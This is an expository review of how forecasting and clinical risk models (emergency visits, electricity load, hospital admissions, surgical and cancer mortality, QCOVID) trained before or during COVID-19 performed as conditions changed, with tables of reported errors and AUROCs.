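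The San Diego researchers tested Google's TimesFM, a foundation model (a large model trained in advance on many other time series). A hybrid of a conventional statistical model and XGBoost had the lowest error, 5 to 42% below that of a two-week moving average, depending on the site and the horizon. The statistical model alone was at most 3% worse than the hybrid, and the health system now uses it. These results come from after the pandemic and show that forecasts can again beat a simple average, but not whether the same methods would have done better in 2019.

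Predictions of crowding may remain reliable through a disruption better than forecasts of patient numbers. At a large academic hospital, a model trained on data from January 2019 to 1 February 2020 predicted whether unusually many respiratory patients would wait more than four hours for a bed. On data from mid-May 2020 to the start of February 2021, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.78 for a model trained on pandemic data. A model brought in from a rural hospital scored 0.51, barely better than chance, so changing hospitals reduced performance far more than changing periods. But these dates exclude the collapse in visits in spring 2020, and AUROC would not show whether forecasts were consistently too high.

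### Outside signals in New Zealand

Susnjak and Maddigan added outside signals, such as the alert level, symptom searches and pedestrian counts, to their forecasts for the two Auckland clinics. Their best model combined the forecasts of four others. They refitted it every week, so its training data came only from normal months before 2020 and included a growing share of pandemic months afterwards.

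Over the whole test, from 2017 to mid-2022, the outside signals (which also included weather and a flu survey) lowered the best model's error from 9.7% to 9.0% at the larger clinic and from 13.5% to 13.1% at the smaller one. Susnjak and Maddigan do not give this comparison year by year, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came during the pandemic. At the larger clinic, adding the signals raised the error of a nearest-neighbour model, which looks for the most similar past days, from 11.3% to 17.5%.

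One of their benchmarks, which uses none of these signals, is a weighted average of visits one week, two weeks, one year, two years and three years earlier. The two most recent weeks carry 60% of the weight.

| MAPE | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (to mid-year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger clinic, best model | 7.5% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| Larger clinic, weighted average | 8.6% | 14.9% | 11.1% | 9.7% |
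| Smaller clinic, best model | 10.1% | 16.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Smaller clinic, weighted average | 11.6% | 17.3% | 16.4% | 13.4% |

In 2020 and 2021 the best model was clearly ahead at the larger clinic. In the first half of 2022 the weighted average matched it there and beat it at the smaller clinic. The researchers chose the weights by experiment, possibly on the same data, and half a year is a short test. Still, a manager in mid-2022 would have had little reason to keep paying for the extra data.

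Once alerts end, the alert level no longer helps with forecasting, and the value of the other signals depends on why they worked. Pedestrian counts worked partly because they indicated the day of the week. The city centre is busiest midweek, when the clinics are quietest, so high counts lowered the forecasts. This relation can hold after a pandemic, but it would change if people kept working from home, and the day of the week can be taken directly from a calendar.

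The search terms are riskier. More searches for symptoms normally mean more patients, but the highest search values came in March 2020, when New Zealand entered its strictest lockdown and visits collapsed. The model therefore learned to predict higher demand when search activity is moderately high and lower demand when it is very high. In a severe flu season after the pandemic, very high search activity could push the forecast down just as more patients arrived. The data end too early to test this, since the country still had its traffic light system of COVID restrictions in mid-2022.

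### Electricity: a correction every day

Electricity forecasters have a large advantage over hospital planners because they can see within hours that a forecast was wrong. Grid operators can store little power, so they measure consumption continuously. A model can therefore adjust to each error before the next day.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) built such a system at EDF, the main French electricity supplier, and described it in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. It starts from a generalised additive model, which adds up separate curves for the effects of temperature, the time of year and other factors. The model also uses demand on the previous day and in the previous week. The researchers trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019, with a separate model for each half-hour of the day. Models of this kind normally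 have an error of about 1%, but in the first weeks of lockdown it was about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

Re-estimating every curve from a few days of lockdown data would be hopeless, so Obst and colleagues left the curves as they were and gave each one a multiplier. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking quantities that change over time, updates the multipliers after each new observation:

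θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + K(t) · [y(t) − ŷ(t)]

Here θ(t) is the list of multipliers, y(t) is actual demand and ŷ(t) is the forecast. The gain, K(t), determines how much each multiplier changes in response to the forecast error. It is large when the estimates of the multipliers are uncertain and small when demand is noisy.

When the base level of demand is the only adjustable number, the filter's gain is P/(P + σ²), where P is the uncertainty about the level and σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise. With P = 1 and σ² = 4, the gain is 0.2. If the forecast is 50 gigawatts and actual demand is 45, the filter lowers the level by 1 gigawatt. With P = 16, the gain is 0.8 and the filter lowers the level by 4 gigawatts. The observation also reduces P, so the next step is smaller.

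A filter that has run through years of stable data has a small P and adapts slowly. Obst and colleagues therefore raised P sharply at the start of the lockdown, because the old multipliers might no longer be right. They tried a "dynamic" form, in which the multipliers can keep drifting afterwards, and a "static" form, which treats them as constant after the break and so adapts less and less.

| MAPE | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
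| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive model, no updating | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, dynamic, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, dynamic, with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Kalman filter, static, with break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |

The filter with a break cut the error by 43% in the first month and by 48% in the following weeks. Even the model without updating became more accurate in the second period, partly because recent demand was among its inputs. The forecasts used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so the errors in every row would have been larger in live use.

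France began lifting its lockdown on 11 May 2020, and slightly more than half the days in the last column come after that date. Obst and colleagues do not report those days separately. The low average error rules out a severe forecasting failure at reopening, but it could hide a week or two of large errors. The data also cover only the first four weeks of a gradual return.

### Borrowed lockdowns

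On the first day of a lockdown, an updating method has no lockdown data to use. Obst and colleagues therefore used data from Italy, which locked down a week before France. They fitted a similar model to Italian demand, measured how its coefficients changed in the first days of the lockdown, rescaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption, and added them to the French model. On 16 and 17 March, the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 1,984 megawatts for the Italian correction, 2,674 for the Kalman filter with a break, and 3,005 for the original model.

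The advantage didn't last. The two countries' lockdowns had similar effects at first, but Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption in the second month. From mid-April to early June, the model that kept following the Italian data had a MAPE of 6.09%, about twice that of the model with no correction. When the researchers kept adjusting the borrowed coefficients to French data, the error was only 1.72%.

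Forecasters can also use a country's own past data. During lockdown, French demand on a Tuesday was much like demand on a normal Saturday, so Obst and colleagues added a forecast that treats every day as a Saturday. On its own it was poor, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but it was usually too low when the other forecasts were too high. They combined all their forecasts using weights that depend on recent accuracy, and adding the Saturday forecast lowered the combined error from 3.01% to 2.54%. From mid-April, including it raised the combined error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

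Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, also used the resemblance between lockdown demand and weekend demand, this time in New York. They trained three neural networks only on weekends from before the state's stay-at-home order and tested them on the ten weeks after it. Training on weekends instead of all pre-order days reduced the errors from 4.48% to 4.04%, from 5.32% to 3.85% and from 4.85% to 4.13%. A weekend model is a good substitute only while people stay at home. It would not be expected to forecast ordinary weekdays well, and the test ended in May 2020, so it did not measure how the models performed after people returned to their normal routines.

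They also tried adding COVID-19 case counts and Google's mobility data, training the networks on weekends and on the lockdown weeks as they accumulated. With case counts, the three networks' errors were 7.15%, 5.38% and 8.05%, all higher than with weather data. The training data went back to 2017, but the case counts were zero until January 2020, so the networks had few examples of how case counts related to demand. With mobility data, only one network improved on its own original error, from 5.32% to 5.21%. Wang and Wang describe the mobility data as a slight improvement, but they are comparing it with the weakest of their three original networks.

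### A competition in the second winter

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition subtitled "Post-COVID Paradigm" and supported by the IEEE, an engineering association. Teams received hourly demand for an unnamed city from March 2017 onwards and had to forecast each hour of the next day. After each submission they received another day's data. The test ran from 18 January to 16 February 2021, which was mid-pandemic despite the subtitle. It therefore measures how well methods adapt after ten months of disruption, but not how well they handle a return to normal.

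The organisers' benchmark repeated the most recent complete day of the same type, such as the last working day. Only nine of the 20 teams that finished clearly beat it, and the top five had errors 20 to 30% below it. All the leading teams updated or retrained their models on data from recent days, and three of the top four combined forecasts from several models. Thirty days were too few to separate the teams in second to fifth place, but the winning team's lead over them was statistically clear. In *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, Farrokhabadi reports that its average error was 10.8 megawatts, about 1% of the city's average demand, compared with 11.8 for the runner-up.

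Two of the three researchers behind the French system, de Vilmarest and Goude, won the IEEE DataPort competition. They trained several models on data up to 1 January 2020 and used Kalman filters to update them from then on (*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, 2021). They also corrected every version using its errors in the latest 24 hours of data.

| Average error in megawatts | Linear model | Additive model | Neural network |
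| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Kalman filter | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Static, with a break in March 2020 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Dynamic, drift rate set on data before 2020 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Dynamic, faster drift set on 2020 data | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The static filter with a break had worked very well in France in the spring of 2020, but ten months after the break it made two of the three models worse than using no filter. The filter resets only once and then gives every day since March 2020 equal weight, so it treats the first lockdown, the summer and the second winter as a single regime. Adjusting a model at the start of a crisis and then assuming that the new conditions will last can therefore produce worse forecasts than making no adjustment.

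The last two rows concern how quickly the filter adapts. A drift rate that suited the stable years was too low for the pandemic, and one chosen on 2020 data did better. But that second rate was tuned to a crisis. In a calm period, a filter that adapts quickly will also respond to random errors, and the competition ended too early to measure how much this would reduce accuracy. De Vilmarest and Goude also tried a method that estimates the drift rate continuously instead of fixing it in advance. Its errors were 11.5, 12.7 and 12.5 megawatts, almost as low as those in the last row.

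Part of their success came from correcting persistent errors in the weather forecasts supplied to all teams, which had nothing to do with COVID-19. A simple correction reduced the average error in temperature from 3.0 to 1.7 °C. Combining forecasts reduced the average error in demand only slightly, from 11.2 megawatts for the best single model to 10.9. Its practical benefit is that a forecaster doesn't have to know in advance which model will be best.

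The winners also kept changing their method by hand. On 8 February, for example, they relied on a single model because it had been the best in the previous week and seemed to do well on Mondays. They later calculated that keeping their first strategy would have given an error of 10.51 megawatts instead of 10.84. A week of results was too little to judge a model by, even with 24 new observations a day.

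### Shops

Retailers also learn quickly how wrong a forecast was, because their tills record every sale, but sales understate demand when stock runs out. If customers want 300 bags of flour a day during panic buying and a shop has only 100, it records 100 sales, and a method that updates itself from sales would underestimate demand by two-thirds. Electricity meter readings rarely understate demand in this way, since customers can normally draw as much power as they want.

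Panic buying also shifts purchases in time. A household that buys six weeks' worth of flour in March may buy none in April. If the shop's forecast adapts quickly, it first rises too far and then falls too far, even though the household eats the same amount of flour throughout. The shop would do better to estimate how much customers have at home, but its sales records do not measure this directly.

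## Admission models trained before COVID and run through it

A static admission model is not updated after it is trained, whereas the electricity forecasters could correct their models after each day's error. Williams and colleagues trained a static model on 133,814 visits to a general hospital near Perth from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023, a total of 455,496 visits.

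The model uses XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are what the triage nurse records on arrival, such as age, urgency, main complaint and the time since the patient's last hospital stay. Transfers to other hospitals count as admissions. Williams and colleagues compared this static model with two versions that they retrained on a schedule.

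| Average over 2018 to 2023 | Static | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Daily bed error | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

(Expected calibration error groups patients by predicted probability and averages the gap between the predicted and actual admission rates. The paper's abstract swaps the bed errors of the two retrained versions.)

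The static model's AUROC had been 0.860 on data from 2016 and 2017, so on average it ranked later patients slightly better. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen little wrong, but an error of 7.42 beds is about 12% of the roughly 62 admissions on an average day.

### How small errors add up to beds

The department saw about 208 patients a day. If every patient's probability is 3.6 percentage points too high, the AUROC stays the same but the predicted total is about 7.5 beds too high.

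An outdated base rate can cause errors of this kind. In the training years, the hospital admitted 30.7% of patients. The last column below shows the error, in beds per day, that would have come from applying that rate to each later year's visits.

| Year | Share admitted | Admissions a day | Error at a constant 30.7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 31.8% | 63 | −2.1 |
| 2019 | 28.7% | 61 | +4.3 |
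| 2020 | 29.7% | 60 | +2.1 |
| 2021 | 29.3% | 62 | +3.0 |
| 2022 | 28.1% | 58 | +5.4 |
| 2023 | 32.5% | 69 | −3.8 |

These errors are smaller than the model's, so the base rate is probably only part of the explanation. Between 2018 and 2023, patients' average age also rose by 1.7 years and their triage categories became slightly more urgent. Both changes raise the model's predicted admissions, so in 2022 it may have predicted more admissions while the hospital was admitting a smaller share of its patients.

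COVID-19 did not cause all of this. The admission rate fell most in 2019, before the pandemic, and rose most in 2023. The mix of recorded complaints also differed greatly from that in the training data in nearly every quarter, including those before 2020. The static model still did about as well as the retrained ones in 2018, so a large change in an input does not necessarily make the predictions much worse.

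The static model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022. All its measures worsened most in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave. Over the whole test, its quarterly AUROC stayed between 0.844 and 0.887, while its bed error ranged from 0.47 to 13.1. The gap between the static and retrained models began to widen after the third quarter of 2020, more than a year before that wave, so local infections alone cannot explain it.

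### Why the training error is a poor baseline

Ordinary fitting matches the predicted total to the admissions in the training data, however badly the model predicts individual days. The roughly 200-fold increase in bed error, from 0.035 on the training data to 7.42, therefore exaggerates how much the predictions worsened.

A fairer baseline would use new patients from a period when conditions had barely changed. The static model's best quarter, with an error of 0.47, is closer to that. Such a low error is further evidence that overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this measure, since chance alone would cause a typical daily miss of about four beds.

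The error of 7.42 beds is therefore mostly persistent bias, and it leaves out most of the day-to-day error. Williams and colleagues describe their retrained models as comparable to the London model of King and colleagues, which had an error of 4.0 beds. But the London figure includes the random errors that cancel out in the Perth figures.

Some of the bias may be unrelated to changing conditions. Williams and colleagues added synthetic admitted patients to the training data to balance the two groups, which can raise predicted probabilities. They also chose bed error and calibration as measures late. The study's registry entry, ANZCTR's *Evaluating the ability of machine learning to predict hospital admissions* (2024), lists accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as outcomes, but not those two. The planned training data were from 2016 alone. These choices don't obviously explain a difference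 as large as that between 0.47 and 13.1 beds, and *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a similar pattern at Perth Children's Hospital, where a static model's bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6 between 2019 and 2024 while its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799.

### What retraining improved

Retraining cut the average bed error at the general hospital by 40 to 46%. The two retraining schedules performed about equally well. The estimated effect of the extra retraining alone was 0.12 beds, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

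However, the retrained models' bed errors also rose over the six years, even as their AUROCs improved. Williams and colleagues point out that each retraining used all the data since 2016, so recent changes had little weight. By the quarterly model's second test of 2022, the quarter with the first major wave made up only about 4% of its training data. The inputs did not include the date, so the model could not learn that recent patients had a different chance of admission from similar patients in 2016.

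Retraining can move the base rate in the wrong direction when it includes old data. From 2016 to the end of 2022, the admission rate averaged 29.8%, lower than in the static model's training data from 2016 and 2017. In 2023 the rate rose to 32.5%. A forecaster using the longer-run average that year would have been 5.7 beds short each day, compared with 3.8 for one still using the 2016 and 2017 rate.

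Some of the improvement in ranking may also come from more data. By 2023 the retrained models had been trained on over 500,000 visits, almost four times as many as the static model. The study has no comparison that holds the amount of training data fixed and changes only its age. But the data grew steadily from 2018, while the gap between the models widened most after 2020, so more recent data probably account for much of the later improvement.

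### Deaths after surgery in Munich

Conditions in Perth moved away from the training data over several years, but at a Munich university hospital they changed within weeks in spring 2020 and then partly changed back. The hospital postponed planned operations, so the remaining surgical patients were older and sicker on average, and the share of emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8%. By summer it had fallen to 18.3%.

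Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, predicted which patients there would die in hospital after surgery. About 1% did. With such a rare outcome, a high AUROC can coexist with many false alarms, so the researchers also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the model flags. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing would score about 0.01 here. Their XGBoost model, trained on patients from June 2014 to March 2020, had these results:

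| Test period | Deaths | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out patients, to March 2020 | – | 0.951 | 0.144 |
| April to May 2020 | 22 | 0.914 | 0.074 |
| June to September 2020 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.150 |
| October 2020 to May 2021 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.177 |
| June to October 2021 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.118 |

The model recovered most of its accuracy without retraining. During the first wave it flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died, a slightly higher share than before. The false alarm rate changed more clearly, rising from 7.3% to 10.6% of survivors. Because there were only 22 deaths, the AUROC's confidence interval runs from 0.871 to 0.957, so the model's ability to rank patients by risk may have fallen by much less or much more than estimated.

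Andonov and colleagues also trained a new model on data that included the first wave. In the period just after that wave, its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.931 for the older model. When both models were neural networks, the new one had an AUROC of 0.747 and the older one 0.907. The researchers conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, when a change may be temporary.

The advice is sensible, but this is weak evidence for it. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data. The researchers also retuned the model, and the new XGBoost version used 275 inputs instead of 587. It was already worse on its own held-out patients, with an AUROC of 0.923. The new model reportedly predicted 46% of deaths after the first wave, with a 95% interval from 19% to 75%, but these numbers match 6 deaths out of 13, and the hospital had 61 in that period.

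The same group later tested whether the choice of algorithm mattered. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used automated machine-learning software to build 269 models from 102,666 operations performed between June 2014 and December 2019. The models' average AUROC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May, and their average area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The death rate was 1.0% in both periods, so a change in that rate cannot explain the decline.

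They also tried three ways of making the models more robust in advance: weighting older data less, training only on the last six months of 2019, and rescaling the numerical inputs. None prevented the deterioration. The first two could hardly have helped, because even the newest training records predated the pandemic and included none from a hospital that had postponed its planned operations.

Kagerbauer and colleagues report that the fall in performance was significant (p < 0.001), but their test treated the models as the sample, and all 269 models were predicting the same 22 deaths. If a few of those patients were unusually hard to identify, most of the models would have done worse. Both Munich studies also use these 2,251 first-wave patients, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Together they show that many algorithms performed worse in the same two months, but they do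 not show how much a model's performance would fall at another hospital.

### Patients who had fewer tests

A pandemic can also change the information a hospital has about its patients. At the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics, a model trained on pre-pandemic data estimates each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Since January 2019, the clinics have used it to prompt doctors to discuss future care with patients whose risk is at least 10%. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, examined 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020.

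The model put 34.7% of appointments above the threshold before the pandemic but only 28.2% from June to December 2020, although the overall death rate was similar. Using each patient's first appointment in a period, Parikh and colleagues found that the share of deaths the model had flagged fell from 58.8% to 42.3%. With a randomly chosen appointment, the fall was smaller, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

One cause was missing blood tests. The model uses laboratory results from the previous six months, and the share of appointments without any such results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In late 2020 the average predicted risk was 1.5% at appointments without results and 14.0% at the others. Some patients without tests were probably healthier, but the model would also predict a lower risk for a patient who stayed away for fear of infection.

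Missing tests explain roughly 0.8 points of the 2.2-point fall in average predicted risk, from 13.2% to 11.0%. If the share of appointments without tests had stayed at 17.7%, and the averages for appointments with and without tests had been the same as those observed in the later period, the overall average would have been 11.8%. Telemedicine explains less than might be expected, because patients seen remotely had an average predicted risk of 10.3%, only slightly below the 11.2% for those seen in person.

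The published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), however, reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly. Both findings can be true because the clinics use a fixed threshold. If a patient's predicted risk falls from 11% to 9%, the doctor no longer gets a prompt, even though the patient's place in the ranking may hardly change. Predicted risks began to return to normal towards the end of 2020.

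A system that always flags the same share of patients avoids this problem, but the proportion of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome can still change. The US Veterans Health Administration gives each veteran in primary care a score for the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed a version trained on 2016 data through to outcomes in early 2021. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the study's main focus, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

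Kolla and colleagues call this performance drift, but the model still ranked veterans about as well as before. At both the start and the end, the highest-scoring tenth included about 48% of all veterans with one of these outcomes. The share of veterans with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so the same-sized group contained more false alarms. The overall AUROC was also stable, though the predicted risks no longer matched actual outcomes among the highest-risk patients. The extra false alarms are a real problem for a care manager, but replacing the model with one that ranked patients equally well would not remove them.

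### Two hospitals where ranking held steady

The strongest evidence against a general decline comes from Germany. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two hospitals. At a community hospital in Nürtingen, they trained on data from 2009 to 2017 and tested on 2018 to 2021. At a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, they trained on 2017 and 2018 and tested on 2019 to 2021. None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC between any two test years, and the largest difference was about 0.014.

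Calibration was less stable. It changed for sepsis and delirium in Nürtingen and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury at either hospital. The share of patients who triggered an alert also changed differently at the two hospitals, for example with the sepsis models.

| Sepsis model | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nürtingen: AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
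| Nürtingen: patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Nürtingen: patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Bad Oeynhausen: AUROC | – | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Bad Oeynhausen: patients with sepsis | – | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Bad Oeynhausen: patients with an alert | – | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

In Nürtingen, sepsis alerts rose by 45%, although sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018. Delirium alerts rose by a similar proportion. The increase began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably came from longer patient records, which gave the models more observations. COVID-19 may have added to the trend, but annual figures from one hospital are not enough to determine by how much.

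The researchers argue that none of this reduced the models' usefulness. They calculated net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones, and found no significant change. But the penalty depends on the alert threshold. For sepsis in Nürtingen, the threshold was a risk of 2.67%, at which one missed case counts as much as 36 false alarms, so the 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients count only about as much as missing 1.5 of the 17 sepsis cases. Nurses who have to answer the alerts might weigh them differently.

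The stable AUROCs also come from a relatively easy test, because the models made their predictions from the record at the end of each stay, when much more information was available than at triage. Testing by calendar year could also hide a short disruption, since a two-month drop, as in Munich, would be averaged with the other ten months. Even so, ranking performance stayed stable for three conditions at two very different hospitals, so a pandemic does not inevitably ruin a model trained before it.

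A smaller study of infections among rehabilitation inpatients supports the same conclusion. In *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction*, a model trained on data from 2018 and 2019 kept an AUROC of about 0.71 on patients from 2020 to 2025. Neither the infection rate nor the main inputs had changed significantly, so the prediction task was much the same as before.

### What made a task robust

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues defined kidney injury by a fixed clinical rule based on laboratory values. For sepsis and delirium they used discharge diagnosis codes, which can change with coding practice. They suggest that these definitions explain the difference in calibration. They also checked whether the kidney injury models looked stable only because kidney injury was more common and provided more data. Calibration still did not shift when they reduced the number of patients or the share with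 kidney injury.

But a well-defined outcome is not enough to keep a model accurate. The Munich models predicted death, which is as clear an outcome as any, and still did worse when the mix of surgical patients changed. The infection model benefited from a stable group of patients and a stable infection rate.

Inputs that depend little on how often patients have contact with staff also help. Fewer tests made patients in Pennsylvania look healthier, while longer records probably made those in Nürtingen look sicker. A model that uses only age and a measurement taken from every patient would avoid much of this problem but would lose information that is useful in normal times.

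A model's robustness depends on how staff use its predictions. Doctors who want to see the highest-risk patients first need only a good ranking, and in most of these studies the ranking changed little or recovered. A fixed threshold is more fragile because small changes in predicted risk can move many patients across it. Bed planning is more demanding still because the probabilities must add up to the right total. Staff also decide whom to admit, so the correct total can change even when the patients do not.

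## Models built during the pandemic and used later

In February 2021, England's health service used a risk model called QCOVID to add 1.5 million people to its list of patients advised to shield from infection. The model's training data came from January to April 2020, when there was no vaccine and few people could get a test, so it was already being used in a different stage of the pandemic. Most of the evidence on such models also comes from within the pandemic, with researchers training a model on one wave and testing it on a later one. These tests show how a model's performance changes as the pandemic continues, but not how it performs in normal times.

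### QCOVID under Omicron

QCOVID estimates an adult's risk of being admitted to hospital with COVID-19 or dying of it. Its inputs come mostly from general practice records and include age, ethnic group, deprivation, body mass index and a long list of illnesses. Its developers released new versions as the pandemic went on. *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission in adults* (Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth version, built from data on 1.3 million people in England who tested positive between 11 December 2021 and 31 March 2022, when Omicron was dominant. The researchers then compared it with the first two versions on 145,397 people from other practices who tested positive in the same months, 461 of whom died.

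The training data for both older versions included only unvaccinated people, and neither version has an input for vaccination. In the test group, 89% of people had received at least one dose. The table gives the C statistic, a version of the AUROC that accounts for when each outcome happened and is interpreted the same way.

| C statistic | QCOVID1 (early 2020) | QCOVID2 (second wave) | QCOVID4 (Omicron) |
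| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths, men | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Deaths, women | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.965 |
| Admissions, men | 0.798 | 0.932 | 0.970 |
| Admissions, women | 0.684 | 0.939 | 0.965 |

QCOVID2 still ranked patients by risk well, matching the new model for deaths among women. But its predicted probabilities of death and admission were much too high. The researchers report "substantial overprediction" in the calibration plots but give no overall figure. They attribute the overprediction mainly to vaccination, better treatment and a milder variant.

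QCOVID4's estimates indicate the rough size of the error. Men with four or more doses died at a rate 92% lower than otherwise similar unvaccinated men. A model that is accurate for unvaccinated men but ignores vaccination would therefore overstate the risk for men with four or more doses about twelvefold. For men with one dose, whose rate was 42% lower, it would overstate the risk by a factor of 1.7.

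The ranking of people by risk probably held because age affects the risk of death so strongly. In the data used to build QCOVID4, people who died were 81 years old on average, compared with 42 for everyone who tested positive. Vaccination lowered the risk at every age but did not make a vaccinated 81-year-old safer than an unvaccinated 30-year-old.

In the earlier versions of QCOVID, people from South Asian and Black ethnic groups had a higher risk of death than otherwise similar white people. That difference was gone in QCOVID4, although Hippisley-Cox and colleagues warn that groups may have differed in how often they took tests.

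The usefulness of an outdated ranking depends on what would replace it. In December 2021 the health service chose people for new antibody treatments from a list of medical conditions. That list covered 3,600 people in the test group, who accounted for 95 of the 461 deaths. The 3,600 people with the highest QCOVID4 scores accounted for 333. For QCOVID2 the number was between 307 and 315, depending on which published counts one uses. QCOVID2 dated from the previous winter and its probabilities were badly inflated, but its highest-ranked 3,600 people still included about three times as many of those who died as the official list did. The comparison is a little unfair to the list, because the doctors who drew it up also considered who was likely to benefit from antibodies.

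The figures for admissions need more caution than those for deaths. QCOVID4's C statistic is the same for both outcomes to three decimal places, in men and in women, which is surprising because admission is usually harder to predict. *Development of a prediction model for 30-day COVID-19 hospitalization and death* (Bui, Bajema and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for death but only 0.80 for hospitalisation, using models built for American veterans who tested positive between March 2022 and March 2023. QCOVID4's developers also tested it on the same months they had trained it on, so the results are a benchmark for an up-to-date model and do not show how well QCOVID4 would perform in later months.

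### Two versions built for different populations

QCOVID1 predicts the combined risk of catching the virus and then becoming seriously ill. Its builders used the whole population because so few people could get a test in early 2020. Given this different purpose, the change across the first row of admissions, from 0.798 to 0.932 to 0.970, should not be read as a model steadily going out of date.

Suppose one person has a 4% chance of infection and a 1% chance of needing hospital once infected, while another has a 1% chance of infection and a 3% chance of needing hospital once infected. Their combined risks are 0.04% and 0.03%, so QCOVID1 would rank the first person higher. If both test positive, that ranking is wrong, because the second person's risk is now three times the first's. This error would have been present on the day QCOVID1 was released, and the study can't separate it from the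 effect of the model's age.

The same question arises for QCOVID2, because the 2023 paper describes its training population in two ways. The methods section has it trained on unvaccinated people who had tested positive, while a note to the results has it based on the whole population. The original publication explains the confusion. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death and hospital admission in adults*, built two QCOVID2 models, one for all unvaccinated people and one only for those with a positive test. (The dates differ too. The 2021 paper puts the training data between September 2020 and May 2021, and the 2023 paper between December 2020 and June 2021.)

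The later comparison almost certainly used the QCOVID2 model for people who had tested positive, because the model predicted too many deaths. Everyone in the comparison had tested positive, so a whole-population model would have predicted far too few. In 2021 the researchers published sample predictions from QCOVID3, the version for vaccinated people, that show how large the difference can be. A 72-year-old man with one dose and an irregular heartbeat had a 0.02% risk of dying of COVID-19 within 70days. If he tested positive, the risk was 5.15%, more than 200 times as high. QCOVID2's overprediction is therefore a fair measure of how the model aged.

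### From the first wave to the second in New York and the Netherlands

A crisis-trained model overpredicts more when the part of the crisis it was trained on was more unusual. The NOCOS model, built from 12 hospitals in the New York area, can be compared with the COPE model, built from Dutch hospitals. Both were trained on patients from March to August 2020. They use emergency department measurements, such as age, oxygen saturation, breathing rate and blood tests, to predict whether a patient admitted with suspected COVID-19 will die or move to a hospice within 28 days. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability over time* (van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) tested the models on patients who arrived between September and December 2020, before vaccination could have made much difference.

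| Model and test patients | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COPE in the Netherlands | 0.82 | 0.8 points |
| COPE in New York | 0.78 | 2.9 points |
| NOCOS in New York | 0.77 | 5.1 points |
| NOCOS in the Netherlands | 0.81 | 4.0 points |

In New York, 21.0% of patients admitted in the first wave died, compared with 10.1% in the second. The Dutch rate hardly changed, from 10.8% to 10.0%. NOCOS, the New York model, predicted that about 15% of New York's second-wave patients would die, about one and a half times the actual rate. The Dutch model, which came from a country with a less deadly first wave, was better calibrated in New York than NOCOS was.

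Both models include the date of admission to capture improvement during the first wave. For later patients, the researchers fixed the date at the end of that wave. They also tested versions without the date and versions trained only on data from March 2020.

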